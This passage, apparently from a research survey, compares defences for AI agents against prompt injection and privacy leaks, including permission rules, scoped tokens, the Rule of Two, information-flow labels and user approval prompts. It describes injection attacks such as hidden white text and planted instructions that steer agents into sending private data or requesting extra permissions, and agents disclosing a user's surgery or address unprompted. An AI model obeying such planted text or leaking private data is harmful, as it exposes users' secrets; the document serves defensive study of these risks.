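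The rule would have stopped the attack with hidden white text, but not the original leak, which is in the last row. A condition on the message could reject the word "surgery", but the assistant might then write "my operation". Restricting what the assistant can read would work better. If it could open only messages from the venue, the medical letter would never reach the model.

Few users would write such rules, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. Progent then checks each proposal with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions always implies another. A change takes effect automatically only if the current rules already allow every call the new rules would allow. Any other change needs approval, so a planted instruction may lead the model to propose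 a new recipient but can't add one without approval.

The proof doesn't show that the initial rules were right. "Answer the venue" contains no email address, so the first draft of the rules might allow mail to anyone until the assistant finds the venue's address. If the assistant then took the address from the stranger's email, restricting mail to that address would count as tightening and need no approval. Shi and colleagues accept that ambiguous requests can produce rules that are too loose.

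### Credentials for a single task

Rules like Progent's run beside the agent, whereas a credential can have limits that the service itself enforces. Auth0 recommends short-lived credentials tied to a specific plan. For the party errand, a token might work for ten minutes and only with the mail server. The Model Context Protocol already requires each token to be limited to one server, which the application names when it requests the token.

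The time limit is easier to get around because refresh tokens can extend access past it, so a grant for one task has to exclude them or cancel them when the task ends. *CreepScope* (2026) points out that authorizing each call correctly is different from keeping privileges minimal for as long as the grant lasts.

A token can also show that an agent is acting for someone. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from 2020, an application can present one token for the user and another for the agent and receive a new token that names both. For the party assistant, it might contain:

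| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Whose authority the token carries | The user |
| act | Who is using that authority | The party assistant |
| aud | Which service should accept it | The mail server |
| scope | What it permits | Sending mail |
| exp | When it expires | In ten minutes |

The mail server could then apply stricter rules to the assistant than to the user, and its log would show which of them sent a message. MCP's core authorization rules don't require a token to name the agent, although the protocol allows extensions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent may take. Naming the agent wouldn't fix every case. A token that names the chief financial officer and the officer's agent still wouldn't name the people in the channel who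 read the agent's answers.

*PAuth* goes further, describing a research system in which submitting a task authorizes only the specific operations needed to carry it out. The system works out which calls each service should receive and attaches to every input a record of where it came from. For the party, the mail server should receive one call, to send a message to the address in the venue's thread. If the address came from the stranger's email, the record wouldn't match and the server could refuse the call. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that dividing a request into expected calls can be ambiguous. PAuth therefore also depends on interpreting the user's request correctly.

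### The Rule of Two

The designs so far limit individual permissions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which capabilities an agent may combine. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

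The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last property also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting files. If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't work without human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The party assistant has all three, so its developer would have to restrict one of them.

| What the developer restricts | How the assistant would work | What the user loses |
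|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It opens mail only from approved senders | Help with enquiries from new venues |
| Private data | It sees the venue's thread and no other mail | Help with finding the right date |
| Outward actions | It writes a draft, which the user sends, and can't open web pages | Some time |

An agent's permissions can also change during a session. The assistant could compare venues on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the mailbox. Instructions planted on a venue's website might still be in the text the model works from, but the assistant would have no way to send the mail out.

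The rule targets attacks, so it does less to prevent leaks like the original one. An assistant that reads only messages from approved senders could still tell the venue about the surgery. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it can fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta's Muse had all three properties when it dealt with Robb's buyers. It read strangers' messages, had access to his address and could reply without his approval. Sentinel may have been the "reliable means of validation", but it evidently let the address through.

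### Protection and usefulness

Evaluating each design requires measuring what it prevents and how much it interferes with the agent's work. AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated attacks described earlier, measures both for two of the four designs.

| Design | Protection | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Finds the cheapest sufficient set of scopes; attacks not measured | Adds 1–6% to running time; simulated users had to confirm 18–60% of requests |
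| Progent | On AgentDojo, attacks succeed 1.0% of the time instead of 39.9%; on ASB, another benchmark, 3.9% instead of 70.3% | Agents complete about as many tasks as before; 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo need approval |
| PAuth | Blocks every adversarial call on AgentDojo | Allows every legitimate task |
| Rule of Two | No measurements published | No measurements published |

Progent's main results come from agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was much easier to hijack than current ones. With the later Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent's rules therefore still help a more resistant model, though fewer attacks would succeed without them.

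In the AgentDojo test, Progent automatically accepted every request to loosen the rules, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the rules and each request, the attack success rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness. Most of the testers Anthropic hired approved a dangerous command, which suggests that automatic acceptance is the more realistic setting.

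Shi and colleagues compared Progent, which checks the inputs to tools, with a filter that removes whole tools the task doesn't seem to need. The filter stopped fewer attacks and interfered with more legitimate tasks, because it could only block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

These scores are weak evidence about leaks through permitted actions. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because booking a hotel is within the task's permissions. They also allowed non-sensitive tools that only read data, so the protection came mainly from limiting what agents could do with the data after reading it. AgentDojo also doesn't test for unprompted disclosures, such as the remark about the surgery, so PAuth's perfect result doesn't show that it prevents them.

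When Zhu and colleagues had leading commercial models choose permission scopes instead of MiniScope, the models matched MiniScope's choice only 70–83% of the time, and most of their errors granted too much. In Xu's later test, six models chose grants from a list. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, no smaller alternative to the chosen grant would have been sufficient. This task was easier because the models didn't have to put the grant together themselves. Even so, in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

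The designs are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that anyone proposing such a design should report how often it refuses legitimate actions and how much work it gives users, as well as how many attacks it prevents.

### When the agent's needs aren't known in advance

An agent whose needs emerge as it works, like the party assistant, gets stuck if the user grants too little access, so a cautious developer may grant everything. Supporters of least privilege reply that the agent can start with little access and request more when it needs it. The assistant might begin with the venue's thread. If the thread doesn't settle the date, it can ask to check the calendar for the 14th and the 21st, and the user can see why it is asking.

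MCP supports this for scopes. If a token doesn't cover an operation, the server returns an error naming the scopes it needs. The application adds them to those it already requested, takes the user through authorization again and retries the operation.

Asking for permissions one step at a time rarely leads to a larger total grant than planning ahead, although in principle it could, for the same reason that choosing scopes call by call can. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows using Google's permissions, and the step-by-step approach reached the smallest possible grant in 98.8–99.5% of them.

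Software support has been patchy. In February 2026 a user of Cursor, a programming tool, reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the only way to add a permission was to log out and start again. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a worse failure. The server named only the scope needed for the current operation, as MCP's security advice recommends. The application then requested that scope without the earlier ones, so each new token lacked a scope the last one had, and the two programs got stuck in a loop. The July 2026 specification fixes this by making the application responsible for combining old and new scopes.

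A drawback of that fix is that it adds permissions with each request but never removes them. An assistant that needed the calendar once would keep access to it for later tasks. MiniScope avoids this by discarding new permissions at the end of a session unless the user has chosen "Always allow".

Attackers can also exploit requests for more access. Planted text can make an agent ask for a permission that the task doesn't need, and the user may assume that the agent has a good reason. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a stricter design for coding agents. The software predicts what a task will need and sets an upper limit on access before the agent has seen any files or tool results. The same limit applies to any other agent that takes on part of the work. Planted text can't raise the limit later, but the agent also can't get access beyond it for a legitimate reason, such as learning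 that the date depends on the calendar.

### When the task needs both the secret and the outbound channel

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send an insurer a claim along with the medical letter. The assistant needs both the letter and the email tool to do this, but the user can still limit the grant to one document, one recipient and one message. A hijacked assistant could then send the letter only to the insurer, which was going to receive it anyway. Under the Rule of Two, the task would still need someone's approval if the assistant also had to read the insurer's emails.

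The party errand is harder, because the assistant needs to know about the user's operation but the venue shouldn't. Google Calendar has a scope that shows only when someone is free or busy. With that scope instead of access to the mailbox, the assistant wouldn't learn about the operation and so couldn't reveal it. But unless the user had blocked out time to recover, the assistant would see that they were busy on the 12th and free on the 14th, and it would wrongly tell the venue that the 14th was fine.

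A developer could split the work between two agents. One would read the mailbox but could return only "14th" or "21st". The other would write to the venue without ever seeing the medical letter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege to delegation similarly, so an agent working on part of a task gets only the access that part requires.

The split works because the answer comes from a short list. If the venue asked what arrangements the host would need on the day, the first agent would have to pass on a description, which could include the diagnosis.

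## The view that the system should control where data can flow

The party errand requires the assistant to read the medical letter and email the venue. Some researchers would allow both, but stop anything derived from the letter from reaching the venue. On this view, safety depends on which data reaches which recipient. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so it holds regardless of what the user thought they had allowed or what the model has inferred.

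Progent's rule for the assistant let through the email that mentioned the surgery because it checked who would receive the message but not where the words in it came from.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) argues against leaving the decision to the model. Existing privacy defences mainly instruct the model to notice when someone is asking for private information and then check for consent. But the other person writes part of the conversation and can make the request look like something else, in which case the model never checks. This can also happen innocently, as when the venue's manager asked about a date, which doesn't look like a request for medical information.

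The alternative is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and checks them before any data leaves the system. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

### Labels and how they combine

A data label has a secrecy part and a trust part. The secrecy part can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but a list of permitted readers suits a mailbox better, because a clinic should be able to read a medical letter that a venue should not. The trust part records whether an outsider could have written or altered the data.

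In symbols, a label is a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). When software derives something from two pieces of data, it gives the result this label:

(*R*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*R*₂, *t*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *t*), where *t* is T only if *t*₁ and *t*₂ are both T

When an agent combines data from two sources, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either source is. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of the two.

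Combining data can therefore reduce who is allowed to read it and how much it is trusted, but never increase either. The software gives each output the combined labels of everything the model has read, because a language model works from everything in its context at once and it is hard to tell which parts shaped a given sentence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) extends the labels to the agent's memory. Otherwise, something the agent learned in a private session could turn up in a group chat weeks later.

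### The check before data leaves

Ordinary code compares the labels with a policy before every tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. Suppose the agent is about to send data with permitted readers *S* to a set of recipients *R*, and the model chose that action in a context with trust level *t*.

| Rule | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted flow | *R* ⊆ *S* | Every recipient may read everything the message draws on |
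| Trusted action | *t* = T | The model had read no untrusted text when it chose the action |

The permitted-flow rule limits what an outsider can get by steering the agent, but it doesn't prevent the steering. If a stranger's hidden text made the assistant try to send them the medical letter, the call would fail because the stranger isn't one of the letter's permitted readers. The trusted-action rule prevents the steering. A developer can require one rule or both for each tool.

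The recipients can also be the members of a group chat. The chief financial officer's agent could then read the salary files but couldn't post figures from them in the company channel unless everyone in the channel was allowed to see the files.

### The venue's question, blocked and allowed

The software can list an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, as Costa and colleagues do, and treat all incoming mail as untrusted. It can treat the user's request as trusted and readable by anyone. In the simplest design, one model reads everything.

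| Step | Label of the new data | Label of everything the model has read |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the assistant to answer the venue | (anyone, T) | (anyone, T) |
| The assistant opens the venue's email | ({user, venue}, U) | ({user, venue}, U) |
| The assistant opens the medical letter | ({user, clinic}, U) | ({user}, U) |
| The assistant tries to email the venue | ({user}, U) | Blocked |

The last step, sending the email, breaks both rules because the venue isn't a permitted reader and the model has read untrusted text. The check blocks the email regardless of its wording. This keeps the surgery secret but also prevents the assistant from doing the errand, since it can't even write "The 21st would suit us better" when the choice of date came from the letter.

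A more careful design keeps both emails away from the planning model. The software stores them in variables that this model can refer to by name but can't read. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and can return only one of the two dates. Suppose the venue's address comes from the user's address book.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of what the planning model has read |
|---|---|---|
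| The user asks the assistant to answer the venue | (anyone, T) | (anyone, T) |
| The software stores the venue's email as *x* | *x*: ({user, venue}, U) | (anyone, T) |
| The software stores the medical letter as *y* | *y*: ({user, clinic}, U) | (anyone, T) |
| The second model reads *x* and *y* and returns "21st" as *d* | *d*: ({user}, U) | (anyone, T) |
| A release rule adds the venue to the readers of *d* | *d*: ({user, venue}, U) | (anyone, T) |
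| The assistant sends "We would prefer the *d*" | ({user, venue}, U) | Allowed |

The venue is now allowed to read *d*, and the planning model had read only the user's request when it chose to send the message. The venue learns which date the user prefers but not why.

The release rule deliberately relaxes a secrecy label, which is called declassification. Someone has to write the rule in advance. The rule is reasonable here because a choice between two dates carries one bit of information, which is too little to convey a diagnosis. Costa and colleagues support such rules by recording in the label how much information an answer can hold. The release rule wouldn't apply to a free-text answer, so the software would block the reply or ask the user.

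### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that selects the data it needs before it talks to another party. One language model reads the user's request and data, and picks the items the task requires. A second model then talks to the other party and has access only to those items. Nothing the other party writes can change the selection, because it is already complete. If the other party asks for something outside the selection, the agent can refer the question to the user.

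The test used 20 invented people, each with 26 items of personal information such as a phone number or a list of medications, and eight tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The attacker claimed that circumstances had changed. In one example, the attacker said that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the agent revealed the user's age.

The selection still relies on a model's judgement, so it isn't deterministic. It also depends on how clearly the user describes the task. When the researchers gave only a general area, such as scheduling, instead of the specific task, the share of private items protected from ordinary questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. Google's Gemini Ultra model labelled which items counted as private, and the researchers reviewed its answers. Some of the labels were odd. For example, it labelled holiday preferences as appropriate to share when arranging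 a job interview, on the grounds that the employer might need to plan shifts.

Mailboxes are harder to handle than these profiles because the information in them isn't divided into separate items. The medical letter contains both the date the assistant needs and the diagnosis it should withhold.

### Writing the whole plan first

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, protects the agent's plan from outside text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model plans the work, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and turns it into structured values, such as a client's name taken from an email. The privileged model's plan is a program, and an interpreter runs it and records where every value came from. For the party, the program might look like this:

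```
thread = search_mail("venue")
letter = search_mail("14th OR 21st")
date = ask_quarantined_model(thread, letter, choices=["14th", "21st"])
send_email(to=venue_address, text="We would prefer the " + date)
```

Text planted in an email could make the quarantined model choose the wrong date, but it couldn't add a line that opens a stranger's website. By the last line, the interpreter has recorded that the date depends on the letter, so a policy can determine whether the venue may receive the date.

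The program is also CaMeL's weakness, because the privileged model writes it before the agent has read anything. If neither email settled the date, the assistant couldn't decide to try the calendar. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), Stanley, Verma and colleagues found that CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than the other systems they ran. They reported its results with GPT-5 because it did much worse with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. They also cite a score of 0% on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks involve many unexpected steps. On five smaller models in *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL appears to have completed 26% to 53% of AgentDojo tasks, with fewer than 2% of attacks succeeding.

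CaMeL's policies also apply to one moment at a time. *CaMeLoT* points out that they can't naturally express a requirement on the whole run, for example that the venue must eventually get an answer.

### Labelling data as the agent plans

FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, lets the agent plan one step at a time. If showing a result to the planning model would tighten the label on what the model has read, FIDES stores the result in a variable instead. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also open the variable, which tightens the limits on its later actions.

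FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, partly because the researchers had marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer labelling a real mailbox wouldn't know in advance which fields attacks would use. In these tests, FIDES also hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was secret, so the results show more about stopping attacks than about preventing leaks like the original one.

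Another Microsoft-led paper, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argues that such tests understate what labels are worth. Systems like FIDES and CaMeL can complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected agent. But real products protect users by asking them to approve each consequential action, so a fair comparison has to count those prompts. Let *v* be the number of actions in a run that break the policy and therefore need approval. For a benchmark of *n* tasks, their main measure is

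TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*) / *n*

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action had a TCR@0 of 24.3%. Adding labels and checks to the same agent raised its score to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but shows the planning model the labels and the rules, so the model can look for a plan that needs no approval. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a source. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. The risk is that the user also vouches for any hidden white text in the email.

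PRUDENTIA did best on WASP, a test in which a browser agent posts comments or votes on simulated websites. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and website. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which never had to prompt the user. These tasks were easy to protect because the agent didn't have to read anyone's posts to do them.

PRUDENTIA's policy can allow a leak even without an attacker, because it lets a message out if the call meets either the permitted-flow rule or the trusted-action rule. Suppose the planning model has the quarantined model write the entire reply from the venue's email and the medical letter, then sends it unread. The planning model has seen only the user's request, so the action counts as trusted, and the remark about surgery goes out even though the venue isn't a permitted reader. Costa and colleagues reason that a disclosure in a trusted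 context "can be assumed to be intentional", but the user in the party example didn't intend this one. Requiring both rules would close the gap but block useful messages more often.

### Asking about one item and one recipient

GAAP, a system built by Stanley and colleagues, starts without a policy and creates one from the user's answers. The agent writes its plan in a small language that lets software track each item of data through the plan. When an item is about to reach a new recipient, GAAP pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. For the party, it would ask whether to send the contents of the clinic's letter to the venue. A user who expected the assistant to send only a date would have good reason to check. GAAP then saves the answer for that item and recipient, unless the user approves the transfer "just once".

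Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets the agent look at results and then write a further plan. That plan inherits the labels of whatever the agent saw. GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures. If the agent gives an airline the user's passport number and later forwards the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number.

GAAP also covers leaks through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an assistant emails a physiotherapist only if the mailbox contains a letter about surgery. Sending that email reveals something about the mailbox, regardless of the email's text. FIDES guarantees only that secret data doesn't flow directly into a message, because Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive. GAAP labels any action that depends on a secret, even when the secret isn't one of the action's inputs.

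GAAP protects only secrecy. An outsider could still steer the agent into doing something harmful that discloses nothing, such as deleting a file.

### Protection, tasks and prompts

The table gives the main results, with an ordinary agent for comparison where the researchers tested one. Gemini Ultra, GPT-4o and o4-mini are now old models.

| System and model | Protection | Usefulness | Prompts to the user |
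|---|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent, Gemini Ultra | Withheld 97% of private items under attack; ordinary agent 45% | Gave 87% of the items it should have; ordinary agent 98% | |
| CaMeL, five smaller models | Fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded | About 26–53% of tasks | |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | No attacks succeeded; ordinary agent 152 | 41–59% of tasks, depending on the setting; ordinary agent 70–99% | |
| FIDES, o4-mini | No attacks, if the user rejects any that reach a prompt | 75.7% of tasks | 36.8 in total |
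| PRUDENTIA, o4-mini | No attacks, on the same assumption | 73.2% of tasks | 19.2 in total |
| GAAP, GPT-5.6 Sol | No attacks succeeded | Up to 10% below an ordinary agent | 1.5 per task |

The totals for FIDES and PRUDENTIA are averages over five runs of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and cover only tasks the agent completed. PRUDENTIA therefore prompted the user about once for every four completed tasks, and FIDES about once for every two.

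GAAP prompts more often because it needs the user's answer for each new pair of item and recipient. It also treats the company that runs the model as a recipient, and without the prompts about sharing data with the model, the average falls to 0.8 prompts per task. Saved answers greatly reduce the number of prompts, from 57 to 7 in one task. But 80 of the 100 tasks in this test were variations on the other 20, so the same items and recipients probably came up more often than they would in daily life.

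Stanley and colleagues also tested a model reviewer and Conseca, in which a model writes rules for each task. Conseca prompted users only 0.2 times per task. However, against each system, five of the seven kinds of attack succeeded on at least some tasks. None succeeded against GAAP, though its designers also assembled the test. But on two public benchmarks, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run as an ordinary agent and took 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

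### Who writes the labels

These guarantees are only as good as the labels they rely on. Listing an email's sender and recipients as its readers is a guess, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely. The list may also leave out someone the user wants to include. The venue's email, for example, would list only the venue and the user, but the user may want the caterer to see it.

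Private information in the user's own request can go unprotected. FIDES labels the request as public by default, so if someone types "say the 21st, I'm having surgery on the 12th", it doesn't protect the information about the surgery. GAAP doesn't protect the request either. Stanley and colleagues expect users to leave private data out of it, for example by writing "given my age" instead of the number. Someone who has misread a consent screen may not know to do this.

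Labels also have to identify the recipient correctly. If Muse had worked like GAAP, Robb could have stored his address as a private item, and Muse would have had to ask him before giving it to Usman. But if whoever described the Marketplace tool had named Marketplace as the recipient instead of the individual buyer, that one approval would have covered every buyer, much as "Allow Always" did.

GAAP also relies on such descriptions to word its prompts, so that a prompt can cover just one file and one address. Without them, the user might have to decide whether to share everything in their files with everyone the mail server can reach, which Stanley and colleagues call unreasonable. They say a description takes minutes to write, and they hope an open-source community will write and check a shared library of them.

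*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require every tool to have labels from the start. Its system marks data from an unlabelled tool as "unknown" and works out the label only when a check depends on it. If it can't, it blocks the call.

Even correct labels may not suit everyone. Michael and Roesner note that CaMeL and FIDES build their policies into the system, so every user gets the same ones.

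### When strict rules block useful work

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an agent can't unblock a message by reading more data, because combining labels can only remove readers. Once the simplest version of the party assistant has read the medical letter, it can't write to the venue again in that session, even to ask about parking.

In their system, APPA, the agent can instead open a temporary branch of itself to read the letter. The branch returns an answer from a fixed list and ends, and the main agent's label stays the same. Planted text could still make the branch choose the wrong answer. In tests that included office workflows, APPA completed 64.2–91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The paper's lead author works at the company Archestra.

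Other researchers try to make the labels more precise. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for the spread of labels to data they have no bearing on. Its method estimates which inputs contributed to a tool call and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than seven alternatives and kept the labels on almost all the calls that carried out attacks. A rule against untrusted data blocked all of those calls. But a wrong estimate could drop a label that matters, whereas combining the labels of all inputs can only err by blocking too much.

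Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, checks the message itself. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something and, when necessary, has a language model compare the text with the user's protected records. "The 21st would suit us better" would probably pass, but the remark about surgery would not. The comparison is still a model's judgement, but the model makes it without seeing the conversation, and the agent can't skip it. In tests where the other party tried to extract private information without prompt injection, FlowSeal leaked 0–3.3% of the protected items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% for the best alternative. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences.

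### Exceptions return the decision to the user

When a rule blocks something the user wants, someone, usually the user, has to make an exception. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that people approve legitimate actions and stop attacks, but also warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve without thinking.

The user can misunderstand an exception as easily as the original permission. A user asked whether the venue may have the contents of the clinic's letter might agree, thinking that the assistant needs the letter to work out the date. The reply would then mention the surgery. This would not violate GAAP's guarantee, because the user had authorized the disclosure. Unless the user had chosen "just once", later messages to the venue could also draw on the letter without a prompt.

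The designers have tried to limit the damage from such mistakes. PRUDENTIA doesn't let users permanently mark private data as releasable. Users approve one call at a time, which Kolluri and colleagues chose because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. APPA ties each exception to a call's exact contents, so the agent can't reuse it for another message. It also lets a fixed rule or a model reviewer grant the exception.

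Better approval prompts could also help. *AOHP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents that replaces private text with placeholders before the agent sees it. When an action needs approval, the system can describe the data's source, the purpose, the destination and the effect. Kolluri and colleagues also suggest showing labels and sources in prompts, since an attacker can't alter the labels, but they leave the design to future work.

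Michael and Roesner looked for designs that demand little effort from users, base their rules on formal principles and enforce them deterministically. Of the 21 they surveyed, 12 kept user effort low, 11 had formally grounded rules and 12 had deterministic enforcement, but none combined all three. AC4A and PRUDENTIA came closest. AC4A lacks a concrete formal basis for its rules, and PRUDENTIA relies too heavily on the user's approval, even though it prompts only about once for every four tasks it completes. Michael and Roesner think a design with all three is achievable. They also found that none of the 21 came with a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

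## Can people judge the permissions they are asked to give?

All four views rely partly on human judgement, because even a system that labels every piece of data has to ask the user about exceptions. They differ on how far to trust that judgement. To judge a request well, a person has to read it and understand what it would allow. If the answer will also cover future actions, the person has to commit to a rule before knowing which cases will come up. A person can fail at any one of these separately, so clearer wording helps someone who reads a prompt without understanding it, but not someone who doesn't read it.

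### What phone users noticed and understood

The oldest evidence comes from Android's early installation page, where users had to accept all of an app's permissions or not install it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and interviewed another 25 in person. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

The interviewees didn't know that the researchers studied security. Of 24 who installed an app during the interview, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 didn't look but knew about them, and 10 didn't know that the page listed them. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped.

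Few people fully understood the permissions. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 (3%) got all three right. A correct answer had to include every right option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included at least one right option, so many people understood part of a permission but not its limits. Android's headings added to the confusion. The permission to make calls was listed under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

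People also found it hard to tell what an app could not do. When the researchers asked whether an app on the interviewee's own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, only 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To rule it out, they had to know that texting needs a separate permission and notice that the app didn't have it. Even a participant who had done some Android programming got this wrong. Someone connecting a mailbox to an agent has a similar problem, because a consent screen describes the access the agent requests, and the user must work out what it still can't do.

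People can refuse a permission without understanding it. Five interviewees could describe a time when permissions had put them off an app, but two of them explained permissions very badly. Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks instead of technical resources, for example "use your data plan" instead of "full Internet access".

### What people understand about agents

Software practitioners should find agents easier to understand than most people do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none.

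Interviewees mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure how an agent decided when to ask for permission, or how it used their data. One wondered where their code went and whether anyone trained models on it. Another said that when several agents worked at once, "you can't really perceive" what they were doing.

The survey's 73.0% is weak evidence of understanding. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of attacks that deceive people through an agent, 75.3% of the 303 participants were confident they could perceive AI risks, but only 2.7% identified the attacks.

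Practitioners used rules of thumb to decide on permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task. These rules make sense in programming, where a major worry is damage to files, but they are less useful against leaks, because private data gets into the text the model works from when the agent reads it. Someone who considers reading safe might have approved every step that led the party assistant to the medical letter.

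Many practitioners avoided the problem by withholding data. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information. Withholding email would have kept the surgery private, but an email assistant can't work without access to email.

Some prompts don't contain enough information for anyone to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, for example because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, which the user can't tell from the prompt.

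Better permission prompts do seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that look harmless unless the user knows what the agent did earlier. In one example, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the file name doesn't reveal that the file contains raw rows.

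The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 s |
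| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last version told the user that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts in any form. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the difference from the full log could be due to chance. Stating the effect made no difference when the violation depended on several intermediate steps.

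Poor information explains many bad approvals, but people with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them more reason to stay alert than they would have in ordinary use. Someone who received 100 prompts a day and spent 33 seconds on each would need 55 minutes a day.

### Attention and the 93% figure

People who see many prompts may start approving them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. A common piece of evidence is that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic published that figure in a March 2026 article on how it built auto mode, but didn't give the number of prompts or the period they covered. In August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

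A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose two people each see 1,000 prompts, 20 of them dangerous. One reads every prompt and refuses the 20 dangerous ones, along with 50 harmless ones because they would prefer a different approach. The other refuses 70 at random without reading any. Both approve 93% of the prompts, but the second person stops only one or two of the dangerous ones.

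The company also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, so users could reject plans more often even if they read both equally carefully.

How often people refuse dangerous requests is a more direct measure. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, about 17% of testers refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may not have read the prompt, or may not have recognized the danger. The published results can't distinguish these explanations because they report only whether the tester approved.

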